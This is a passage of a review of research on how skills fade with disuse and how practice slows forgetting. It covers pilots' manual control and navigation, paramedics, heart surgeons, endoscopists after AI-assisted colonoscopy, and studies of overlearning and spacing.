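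An invented example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose people lose 0.9 standard deviations of skill on simple tasks in the laboratory and 0.3 in real jobs, and lose 0.2 more on complex tasks in each setting (1.1 and 0.5). If 40 of the 50 studies of simple tasks take place in the laboratory and the rest in real jobs, while only 10 of the 50 studies of complex tasks take place in the laboratory, the average loss is 0.78 for simple tasks and 0.62 for complex ones. Skill at complex tasks would seem to last longer even though it fades faster in both settings.

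A complex task can also seem durable because people never learned it properly. Goodwin points out that researchers use "better retention" to mean either a higher score after the break or a smaller drop during it. Goodwin and colleagues were surprised to find no significant link between the number of steps in a task and how well the captains performed it. The task with the most steps was creating and sending a standard report of an enemy sighting. Only 22% of the captains could do it at the end of the course, and 24% could do it eight weeks later, so judged by the drop alone, it was one of the best-retained tasks in the study.

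## Which flying skills last and which fade

The belief that people forget procedures sooner than continuous control rests largely on research on pilots, who have to do both at once. A pilot flying in cloud moves the controls to hold her height and heading (manual control) and keeps looking from one instrument to another to check that the aircraft is doing what she wants (scanning). She also has to remember the steps of each procedure, keep track of where she is and what comes next on the route (navigation), and work out which instrument is wrong if two disagree (diagnosis).

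### Control and procedures after a complete break

In a classic 1971 study of how pilots forget instrument flying, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying at all, and tested them four months later. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' scanning and manual control had held up surprisingly well when they had learned these skills thoroughly. Their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, as had their ability to picture the aircraft's position, do mental arithmetic and recognise abnormal situations.

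A test at a single interval can't show when the decline begins. NASA wanted to know when it begins because it expected missions of a year or more, on which astronauts would go months without using critical skills. It paid Boeing to investigate, and Sitterley and Berge (1972) reported the results in *Degradation of Learned Skills*.

Forty-five Boeing engineers and scientists, 35 of whom had never controlled an aircraft, were trained to steer a simulated spacecraft by hand from launch into orbit. Each flight lasted 6 minutes and 44 seconds. Early in the flight, a light warned that the attitude indicator, which shows how the spacecraft is tilted, had failed. The trainee had to switch on the automatic control, press a button to test the system, read a meter, and choose one of three sequences of actions depending on the reading. The hardest version required four such decisions. Because the automatic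 control took over the steering, the emergency didn't affect the scores for manual control.

Trainees needed an average of 34 flights (nearly four hours of steering) and 187 runs through the emergency procedure to qualify. Twenty-five of them then went without practice for one, two, three, four or six months, with five people in each group. Every group had the same tasks, so differences between tasks don't confuse the comparison between intervals, although five people per interval is very few.

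Manual control held up reasonably well for two months. At three months, the average altitude error on reaching orbit was 2,700 feet, up from 868 feet at the end of training. Errors on the four measures of control peaked at 1.7 to 3.1 times their original level. The emergency procedure took about five times as long after one month and 17 times as long after four. People still pressed the first button fairly promptly, taking 1.8 seconds at three months compared with about 1 second at the end of training. They lost most of the time later, deciding what each meter reading meant and remembering what to press next.

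Sitterley and Berge concluded that the procedure had degraded several times more than the steering. It is believable that the procedure degraded more, but the size of the gap isn't reliable, because it compares procedure times in seconds with steering performance in feet. After 187 repetitions, people were so quick that even a short hesitation multiplied their time. They also had a folded flow chart of the procedure in the cockpit, which they could open once the flight had begun. Nobody made an error after one month, so at that stage people may have been slow because they were reading the chart. That delay would be harmless in an emergency that allows several minutes, but not in one that allows ten seconds.

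Oddly, the six-month group showed no loss on two of the four measures of control. Sitterley and Berge suspected that its members had forgotten how to combine the parts of the task, and had concentrated on matching the altitudes and climb rates on their reference card while neglecting the rest. If so, they scored well on those two measures because they had forgotten part of the skill. But the evidence for this explanation was anecdotal, and with only five people in the group, the result could also be chance.

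### Control in new and experienced pilots

Manual control seems to fade much more in people who have only just learned it. Childs, Spears and Prophet retested newly qualified private pilots for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator (*Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, 1983). Of the 42 pilots who started, 21 took the final test. An instructor flew with each pilot in a small Cessna and marked every part of 29 tasks as satisfactory or an error. The average error rate across the 27 tasks that Childs and colleagues could analyse rose from about 9% when the pilots qualified to 38% after 16 months and 42% after 24 months.

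The table gives the share of items that pilots performed correctly on six of the tasks:

| Task | On qualifying | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and other checks before take-off | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Engine failure during flight | 92% | 88% | 67% | 77% |
| Steep turns | 79% | 54% | 51% | 38% |
| Landing at an airfield without a control tower | 94% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
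| Tracking a radio beacon | 79% | 68% | 48% | 50% |
| Compass turn with no view outside | 74% | 51% | 40% | 33% |

These intervals run from the day the pilots qualified, and many of the pilots flew in between. At the final test, an average of about five months had passed since their last flight, so the last column doesn't show the effect of two years without flying.

Pilots still did the checks before take-off well because they read them from a checklist. Most of the other results fit the usual account less well. Steep turns depend heavily on handling the controls, yet after two years pilots got fewer than half as many items right as when they qualified. They lost much less on the engine failure, which is an emergency procedure. Childs and colleagues reviewed the errors and found that many involved thinking or procedure. For example, 70% of the pilots used the wrong procedure to begin at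 least one of the practice stalls. But this analysis was exploratory, and it explains the stalls better than the steep turns.

Experience is a more likely explanation. These pilots had flown an average of only 162 hours by the end of the study. The 16 airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested in a Boeing 747-400 simulator averaged 17,844 hours, and their manual control skills had faded much less.

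Casner and colleagues compared flying by hand with and without a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls. A pilot who follows it can scan the instruments much less, because the computer has already combined their readings. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they ever practised with both off.

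Even so, most of them flew well with both off. On the approach to the runway, they kept within 10 knots of the assigned speed in 45 of 48 cases and never strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. They had more difficulty with the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it. (These counts come from Casner and colleagues' table. Their text describes the difference the other way round.) Scanning may therefore be the weaker of the two skills when a pilot is busy.

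Nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the conclusion that these skills are "largely intact" rests on how well they flew on the day. The results can't show how much skill they had lost.

### Navigation and diagnosis in working pilots

Casner and colleagues then turned off the flight management computer, which normally handles navigation, and asked the pilots to find their way using radio beacons. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They were much worse at keeping track of the route:

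- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read aloud from the chart.
- Four failed to set the course for the final approach.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway.
- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without any of these errors.

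To test diagnosis, Casner and colleagues disabled the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they were worse at identifying the fault. When their own altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 pilots visibly checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which still worked, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots identified it, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

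The evidence that forgetting caused the errors is weaker for diagnosis than for navigation. All 16 pilots said they had practised beacon navigation a lot in early training and never practised it now. But three said they had never had much training in diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, and seven said they still practised this at least sometimes. Those seven did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

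### Why watching the automation is not practice

These airline pilots flew regularly, averaging 623 hours in the previous year and 13 hours in the previous week. But a pilot can enter the whole route into the flight management computer before departure, and the computer then does the calculations, tracks the aircraft's position and steers to each new point on the route. The retention interval for skills the computer has taken over continues even while the pilot is at work, so a captain who landed a 747 yesterday may not have navigated by beacons for ten years.

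Airlines expect pilots to check what the computer is doing, which could in principle maintain the skill. Suppose the computer shows that the aircraft should begin its descent 90 miles before the airport. One pilot works out the distance herself. She has 30,000 feet to lose and allows three miles per thousand feet, which gives 90 miles. Another looks at the number and thinks it seems about right. Both have monitored the computer, but only the first has practised planning a descent. The second has done something closer to a recognition test, but if the computer fails, she will have to produce the answer herself.

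Pilots may also pay less attention to the flight when the autopilot is on. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots in the simulator whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions. Pilots' minds sometimes wandered in quiet periods, although automation was supposed to give them more time to plan ahead.

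Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have fallen out of the habit of following the route when the computer is flying it, and lost skill as a result. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people may also be less attentive in general, which would make them both daydream more and navigate worse on the day, without any loss of skill over the years. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some pilots to work out each step themselves during normal flights while others monitor as usual, then testing both groups without the computer a year later. Casner and colleagues call for research on whether active monitoring preserves skill, though they doubt whether people can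 keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

### Practice that did help

Real flying practice delayed skill loss among the new private pilots. Some of them took about 40 hours of instrument training in the first eight months after qualifying. Their error rate rose by 6 percentage points in that time, compared with 27 points for pilots who had no further training. The benefit extended to tasks the instrument course didn't cover, such as landing on a short runway. But over the next eight months, when the same group had much less instrument training, their error rate rose by more than 21 points.

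A study of F-16 pilots shows how ordinary work can make skill decay hard to detect. In *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011) gave teams of four pilots a week of combat training in linked simulators and brought them back after three or six months. Of the 27 teams that signed up, 18 (72 pilots) provided complete data. No measure of mission success changed significantly, including how many enemy aircraft the team stopped and how many of its own it lost.

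On five measures of how well teams kept out of range of enemy aircraft, the three-month group got worse by 7% to 42%, while the six-month group improved by 23% to 59%. The measures overlap a good deal, so this is closer to one strange result than to five. The pilots continued their normal duties and training between the tests, and Holt and colleagues suggest that the six-month group may have been retested during a period of heavier practice. They couldn't check this because no pilot completed all the weekly activity records they had asked for.

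Holt and colleagues still strongly suspect that skills decayed. They point out that nearly every mission had succeeded by the end of the first week, which left little room to measure small losses, and that some teams probably prepared for their return. These are good reasons to doubt that the study proves nothing faded, but they aren't evidence of decay. The study provides very little evidence about what would happen to a fighter pilot who stopped flying for six months.

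### Recency rules

Regulators use recency rules to limit how long pilots can go without flying before they need more practice or another check. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues described in 2014, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules if she carried no passengers. The limit for flying under instrument rules was six months. Casner and colleagues think the early research influenced this difference, since instrument flying relies more on the skills that fade first.

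The evidence supports a shorter limit for instrument flying, but it doesn't establish that the limit should be six months. Mengelkoch and colleagues found significant losses in cognitive skills after four months, and the Boeing trainees were much slower at their emergency procedure after one month. None of these studies compared a six-month limit with a shorter or longer one. Six months may still be a sensible compromise, because frequent practice is expensive and a regulator doesn't need to prevent every loss.

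The two-year limit for visual flying is harder to defend, at least for new pilots. Among those who had no further training after qualifying, most of the decline in skill happened within eight months. The limit relies on manual control skills lasting, which they do in pilots who have learned them thoroughly but did not in this group.

In 1983 the FAA required private pilots to fly with a reviewer every 24 months, but did not specify which skills the reviewer should check. Pilots therefore had to recognise many of their own weaknesses and seek training for them. To test whether they could, Childs and colleagues asked pilots to predict their performance before the eight-month test. The predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with overall error rates, so pilots had some idea of how rusty they were. They were less accurate about individual tasks, where the average correlation between their ratings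 and their performance was 0.36. Written exam scores had a correlation of −0.29 with error rates, which was not statistically significant. Self-assessments and written exams are therefore poor substitutes for a flight test.

Time since the last flight is also a limited guide. Childs and colleagues cite an earlier study of private and commercial pilots by Hollister and others, in which the best predictor of performance was how much pilots had flown, on average, since qualifying. Together, that average, total flying hours and years since qualifying explained only about a quarter of the variation between pilots.

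The larger problem for airline pilots is that their flying hours may include almost no practice of the skills that automation has replaced. The 747 pilots would have satisfied any rule that counted only recent flying hours, but 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error when they had to navigate without the computer. A rule aimed at those skills would have to specify the task. For example, it could require pilots to fly an approach in a simulator every few months with the flight director and the moving map switched off.

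## Whether time away from a task harms real outcomes

A rule requiring recent practice is worthwhile only if people who have practised recently get better results in real work. Simulator scores can't show this, because a colleague or an alarm might catch the same mistake in a real aircraft. Medicine provides better evidence, since hospitals and ambulance services record who treated each patient and what happened next. The most relevant studies follow paramedics, heart surgeons and endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera).

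### Recent practice and total experience

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara are paramedics. Anna and Ben have each treated 40 cardiac arrests in their careers, and Cara has treated five. Anna and Cara both treated one last week, but Ben's last was eight months ago.

If Ben's patients die more often than Anna's, he may have lost skill during the gap, and a refresher might restore it. If Cara's patients die more often than Anna's, she probably never had enough practice and needs more cases rather than a refresher. Either difference may also have causes other than skill. Ben, for example, may work in a remote district where most patients are beyond help by the time he arrives, or he may have a weaker partner.

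These explanations can seldom be separated cleanly in real data, because someone who rarely does a task usually has long gaps between cases and few cases overall, and often works in an unusual setting as well.

### Paramedics and cardiac arrests

*Paramedic exposure to out of hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation* (Dyson, Bray and colleagues, 2016) linked the employment records of 4,151 paramedics in the Australian state of Victoria to a register of 48,291 cardiac arrests between 2003 and 2012. Paramedics attempted resuscitation in 44% of the arrests. The median paramedic attended two cases a year, and 11% attended none. An earlier paper by the same group, *Paramedic exposure to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest is rare and declining in Victoria*, estimated that a paramedic would wait an average of 163 days for a case, and up to 12.5 years for one involving a child.

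The table shows how survival varied with the number of resuscitations the treating paramedics had attended in the previous three years. An odds ratio above 1 means better odds of survival than with the least practised crews, after adjusting for known predictors of survival. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Cases in the previous three years | Patients who survived | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
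|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 7% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Over 6, up to 11 | 12% | 1.26 (1.04–1.54) |
| Over 11, up to 17 | 14% | 1.29 (1.04–1.59) |
| Over 17 | 17% | 1.50 (1.22–1.86) |

Dyson and colleagues also looked at the time since a team's last case. Patients had lower odds of survival if their team had gone six months without a case than if it had treated one within the past month (odds ratio 0.70, interval 0.54 to 0.91). This result is reported in *Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Experience and Exposure to OHCA resuscitation* (Bray, Finn and colleagues, 2019), a review for the international committee that advises on resuscitation (ILCOR). If 15% of patients survive with a recently practised team, about 11% would survive with a team that had gone six months without a case (range 9% to 14%).

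A loss of four patients in every hundred would be serious, but it is hard to be confident that the gap caused it. The raw survival rates of 7% and 17% give an odds ratio of about 2.7, which fell to 1.50 after Dyson and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure. Those differences therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent benefit of practice, and there may well be other, unmeasured ones.

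Paramedics with more exposure were less likely to attempt resuscitation, which may have biased the survival comparison. If they had become better at recognising hopeless cases and did not try to resuscitate those patients, the survival rate among those they did try to resuscitate would have risen without any improvement in their CPR.

Years of service made no clear difference. Crews with a median of more than 11 years in the job had odds 1.09 times (0.91 to 1.29) those of crews with five or fewer. But years are a poor measure of experience with something this rare, so total experience may still matter. A paramedic who sees one arrest a year for 20 years has treated fewer than one who sees six a year for four. The six-month result also doesn't separate the effect of recent practice from that of total experience, because teams with no case in six months will mostly be teams with few cases in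 three years.

Other studies add only a little evidence. *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume* (Tuttle and Hubble, 2018) found that North Carolina paramedics with at least 15 cardiac arrest cases in five years had 22% higher odds of restarting the patient's circulation, although many patients whose circulation is restarted die later in hospital. Two other studies found no link between exposure and survival, but they did not adjust for differences between patients. Bray and colleagues rated all the evidence as very low certainty.

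They nevertheless suggest that ambulance services monitor how often their staff attempt resuscitation and try to put someone with recent experience on each team. ILCOR's *EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1* (2025) lists no new studies and leaves the advice unchanged. The advice seems reasonable despite the weak evidence, since a recently practised colleague should help whether the others have forgotten the skill or never had enough cases to learn it.

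### Heart surgeons' days away from operating

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, dealt with total experience much better. They studied 56,315 coronary bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. In simplified form, their model is:

risk of death = *b* × days away + surgeon's and hospital's recent volume + patient's characteristics + surgeon + hospital + year

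The "surgeon" term accounts for whatever stays the same about each surgeon, such as talent or training, so the estimate of *b* comes from comparing each surgeon's results after longer breaks with their own results after shorter ones. Career experience hardly changes between Monday and Thursday, so it can't explain the difference.

The table shows how many percentage points each extra day away added to the risk of dying in hospital. Each interval extends 1.96 times the published standard error above and below the estimate.

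| Patients | Died in hospital | Per extra day since any operation | Per extra day since last bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56,315 | 2.72% | 0.067 (0.018 to 0.116) | 0.032 (0.003 to 0.061) |
| 16,702 emergencies | 3.95% | 0.202 (0.080 to 0.324) | 0.038 (−0.017 to 0.093) |
| 33,106 treated by high-volume surgeons | 2.47% | 0.168 (0.082 to 0.254) | 0.083 (0.030 to 0.136) |
| 9,853 emergencies treated by high-volume surgeons | 3.48% | 0.398 (0.200 to 0.596) | 0.209 (0.082 to 0.336) |

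Helmchen explained the first result to the US national broadcaster NPR, in a piece that New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) carried. Of 100,000 bypass patients, about 2,700 die before leaving hospital, and each extra day the surgeon has been away adds about 70 deaths. The average gap in the data was only two days and most were under a week, so the presenter's inference that a two-week holiday would make a big difference goes beyond most of the data. Multiplying the daily effect by 14 would raise the death rate by about a third, but an earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, by Hockenberry, Lien and Chou, suggests that the effect levels off. Compared with a break of up to two days, deaths were 11–14% higher after 3 to 14 days and 22% higher after longer breaks.

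Patient selection could explain the higher death rate if surgeons returning from a break operate on their sickest patients first. Hockenberry and Helmchen found no link between days away and either the number of other illnesses a patient had or the chance that the patient had come in with a heart attack. They also looked separately at emergencies, because the on-call rota largely decides who operates on them. The effect was three times as large in that group, though it should have been smaller if surgeons' choice of patients were the cause.

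The timing of operations is harder to rule out as an explanation. The average gap between operations was two days, so many of the longer gaps must be weekends and days off. A surgeon who operates on an emergency patient after two days without operating may be working on a Sunday, when fewer colleagues are around. Hockenberry and Helmchen couldn't test this because the state had removed the day of the week from the data to protect patients' privacy. They note that weekends did not explain the effect in Taiwan, which makes them a less likely explanation in Pennsylvania but doesn't rule them out.

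Even if the effect is real, it seems too fast to be ordinary forgetting. In the 2025 meta-analysis, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and most participants were far less experienced than these surgeons, who had left medical school an average of 24 years earlier. We can't convert that decline into deaths, but it would be surprising if surgeons this experienced forgot how to do a bypass in a few days.

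Hockenberry and Helmchen think that surgeons become less attentive after time away from operating. Costs fell by about 0.6% for each day away, as they might if surgeons were missing complications and so not treating them. A clumsier surgeon would presumably take longer and order more tests, which would raise costs. This evidence comes from billing records, and nobody directly observed surgeons missing complications. Reduced attention also fits the finding that days since any operation mattered more than days since the last bypass, because other surgery would keep a surgeon alert.

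Some of the performance lost during time away may depend on familiarity with a particular team. Huckman and Pisano found that surgeons who worked at several hospitals got better results at a given hospital as they operated more there, but operating more elsewhere did not significantly help. A surgeon returning from a break may still have her manual skill but coordinate slightly less well with her colleagues.

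### Endoscopists after AI assistance

People can also go without practicing a task while they are at work, as the airline pilots did with navigation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for something similar at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

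Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so it is unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done.

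Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the decline. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the endoscopists kept working without it. They performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. If AI did cause the decline, a change of habit is a more plausible reason than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists came to rely on the AI and grew less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

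There are also good reasons to doubt that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to take people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in ways that age and sex don't capture. The endoscopists may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times, which would have helped to check this.

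The colonoscopies done with AI strengthen these doubts. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, but the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when using it, less than they had found unaided before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues instead propose that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their unaided endoscopists had already lost skill. That is possible, but a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for it.

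Chance may have played a part too. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, and the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average when measured again. This could explain why some groups fell further than others, but it explains the overall fall only if the clinics' combined rate was unusually high that autumn.

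Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings. An editorial on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points to signs that endoscopists learn from working with AI.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but interpret it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and focus more on other parts of the job. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off. However, the endoscopists in the study already worked without AI about half the time, so if AI did cause the decline, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. In a reply printed with the letter, three members of the study team describe their work as hypothesis-generating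 and call for trials.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

The trial at the Polish clinics randomised the days on which endoscopists used AI, and every endoscopist used it on some days. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to randomise the endoscopists. Half could use AI for six months while the rest worked without it, and then everyone could work without it on patients allocated at random. Both groups would go through the same changes in screening policy and workload. An easier option would be to follow similar clinics that had not yet bought the AI over the same months.

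Nobody is likely to let researchers randomly keep surgeons out of the operating room, though Hockenberry and Helmchen mention it as the ideal. For paramedics, chance already causes much of the variation in time between cardiac arrest cases. Two paramedics on the same rota at the same station will have different gaps because cardiac arrests are unpredictable. Researchers could compare each paramedic's results after short and long gaps, holding constant her station and her number of cases over the past three years. That would separate the effect of the gap from that of total experience, and from most differences in patients and colleagues, far better than comparing one crew with another.

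A trial could also give a practice session to a random half of the crews that had gone six months without a case. If the session raised survival from 11% to 15%, the trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Paramedics in Victoria attempted about 2,100 resuscitations a year, and crews without a recent case handled only some of them, so a single ambulance service might need many years to enroll enough patients.

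## How the amount and spacing of practice slow forgetting

Trainers can't decide when the next emergency will happen, but they can decide how much people practise and how far apart the sessions are.

Many courses stop once the trainee has performed the task correctly. Psychologists call any practice beyond that point overlearning, a slightly misleading name because a trainee who has performed a task correctly once may still have more to learn. For example, someone who performs a procedure without error only half the time has a 75% chance of at least one perfect run in two attempts.

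### Extra practice on a machine gun

Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, trained US Army reservists to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun from memory. They scored 35 procedures and corrected each mistake as it happened. Everyone practised until they had done the whole task once without error, which typically took about 30 minutes.

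One group stopped there. A second group immediately did the same number of trials again, which took another 15 to 20 minutes. A third group did the same number of extra trials four weeks later. Eight weeks after the first session, everyone tried the task again and then practised until they performed it perfectly again.

| Group | Soldiers | Errors on first attempt at 8 weeks | Trials needed for a perfect run |
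|---|---|---|---|
| No extra practice | 14 | 6.21 | 2.43 |
| Extra practice immediately | 10 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Extra practice after 4 weeks | 12 | 2.67 | 1.58 |

Immediate extra practice cut errors by 65%. The soldiers were still learning during the extra trials, since the group's average time fell from 190 seconds to 152. Counting mistakes would not have shown this, because only two soldiers in the group made any during those trials, one each.

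The third group did about as well as the second at eight weeks, although it had practised more recently. But before its extra practice at four weeks, it had made 5.25 errors on the first attempt, so those soldiers would have been badly out of practice in an emergency that week. The second group did better after eight weeks than the third had done after four, though the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test.

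Schendel and Hagman suggest that the Army could hold half as many refresher sessions and make each one twice as long. That would save money on any task where setting up the session costs more than the practice. But they tested soldiers over only eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether this would work with refreshers six months or a year apart.

### Whether the benefit lasts

Earlier reviewers had called overlearning the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. Arthur and colleagues expected their 1998 meta-analysis to confirm this, but 83% of their data points had no information about overlearning. The remaining 30 or so covered different tasks and retention intervals, and were too few to test the idea properly.

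A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found that overlearning improved retention of both physical and cognitive tasks, according to a summary by Driskell and Mullen (1995) in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*. The benefit disappeared after about five or six weeks, though it faded more slowly for physical tasks. Driskell and Mullen recommend more training every three to four weeks to keep performance at its best.

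The figure of five or six weeks is less certain for cognitive tasks. *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) examined the 11 studies of cognitive tasks in the 1992 analysis. Overlearning raised later scores by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, but nine of the studies tested people only within a week and none waited more than four weeks, so they can't show when the benefit disappears. Two of the studies also delayed the extra practice to another day, so they measured the effect of spacing as well.

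Rohrer and colleagues ran their own experiments with longer intervals. In the first, 130 students learned which countries ten obscure cities are in. Half went through the list five times with feedback, and the other half went through it 20 times. After a week, the students with more practice remembered 70% of the countries and the rest remembered 31%. After nine weeks the figures were 24% and 17%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the students with less practice had never managed a perfect run, so the experiment probably overstates what overlearning adds.

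In the second experiment, 88 students studied either 10 or 20 rare words for the same total time. The students with the shorter list remembered a much larger share of it after a week (64% against 38%), but the difference was small after four weeks (22% against 18%).

These results seem to conflict with the large benefit Schendel and Hagman found at eight weeks. The type of task may explain the difference. A half-assembled machine gun offers some clues about which part comes next, whereas nothing about the name Talara suggests that it is in Peru. But only ten soldiers had the immediate extra practice, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

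Most emergency procedures probably fall between the two. Rohrer and colleagues consider overlearning an inefficient way to remember facts for long, but they make an exception for safety procedures and other cases where forgetting would have dire consequences. That exception seems right, because twenty more minutes of practice is worth doing if it prevents several errors in the first two months, even if the benefit is gone by the end of the year.

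### Why separate sessions help

People remember more when they spread the same practice over separate sessions, which is called the spacing effect. An operator who rehearses an emergency shutdown five times in a row can do the fifth run largely by copying the fourth, but if he returns a week later, he has to recall the steps. *Towards best practice in developing motor skills*, a review of simulator training for new surgeons, describes this recall as a leading explanation for the effect. Recalling a skill opens the memory to change, and the brain then stores it again more firmly, along with any corrections. No single theory explains all the results, though.

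Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, pooled 63 studies and found that people who spaced their practice performed 0.46 standard deviations better, on average, than people who practiced all at once. The advantage varied with the task and the time between practice trials.

The machine-gun experiment had only 10 and 12 soldiers in its two groups, which gave it about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of that size. The groups' similar scores are therefore weak evidence that spacing makes no difference to how well people remember procedures.

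### How long the gap should be

The best gap between sessions depends on how long people need to remember what they learned. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) found this pattern in a meta-analysis of 317 experiments on verbal recall. But most experiments compared only a few gaps and one or two retention intervals. In some, people also restudied the material until they knew it again, so people with longer gaps got more practice as well as more spacing.

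Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) avoided that problem by giving everyone the same amount of review. They taught little-known facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For any given test date, recall improved as the gap grew longer, then gradually declined.

The best gap grew with the time between the review and the test, but much more slowly. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was about 20–40% of the week, or one and a half to three days. For a test a year after the review, it was about 5–10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

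Nobody knows when an emergency will happen. A trainer whose staff might go a year without one could plan for the full year and hold the second session about a month after the first. Holding it too late would harm long-term memory less than holding it the next day, because recall declines only gradually as the gap between sessions grows past the best length. However, an emergency could happen during that month, while staff are only partly trained. One solution is to train them thoroughly in the first session and treat the second as an addition.

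These experiments included only one review, so they can't show how often to repeat refreshers after the first. They also tested memory for facts, and the best gap for a physical procedure could be quite different.

### Spacing on complex tasks

Most research on spacing has used word lists or simple movements. Arthur, Day and colleagues could find no earlier study of how spacing affects a complex cognitive skill over a long break (*Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, 2007). They trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation, in which players decide on tactics and allocate ships and aircraft. After eight weeks without practice, people who had trained on the more spread-out schedule had retained more.

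Some of the trainees also watched video clips of good and bad play during the break, which helped them adapt to new demands in the simulation afterwards. Watching clips may therefore help people handle emergencies that differ from the ones they practiced, and it costs much less than bringing them back to a simulator.

Spacing may not benefit everyone equally. Ruitenburg, Guldemont and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge*, had 61 primary school pupils practise solving maths problems. The effect of spacing depended on how well the pupils did in their first practice.

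Using the same fixed gap between practice sessions for everyone ignores such differences. It also ignores the time that practice takes, as Eglington and Pavlik (2020) point out in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*. In their experiments, people recalled up to 40% more items when a mathematical model chose what to practise and when.

Asking trainees when they need a refresher is simpler, but it may not work. Schendel and Hagman asked the reservists how many trials they would need to get back to a perfect run. The correlation between their guesses and the number they needed was just 0.08. Although 73% of the guesses were within one trial of the right answer, a close guess was easy because the soldiers needed only about two trials on average.

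### The Predictive Performance Equation

The Predictive Performance Equation, which US Air Force researchers helped to develop, uses the times and scores of a person's past practice sessions to predict how well they will perform at any future time, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models* describes how the equation combines parts of earlier models of learning and memory.

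The version in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, which applies the equation to scores from Lumosity's brain-training games, has four parts:

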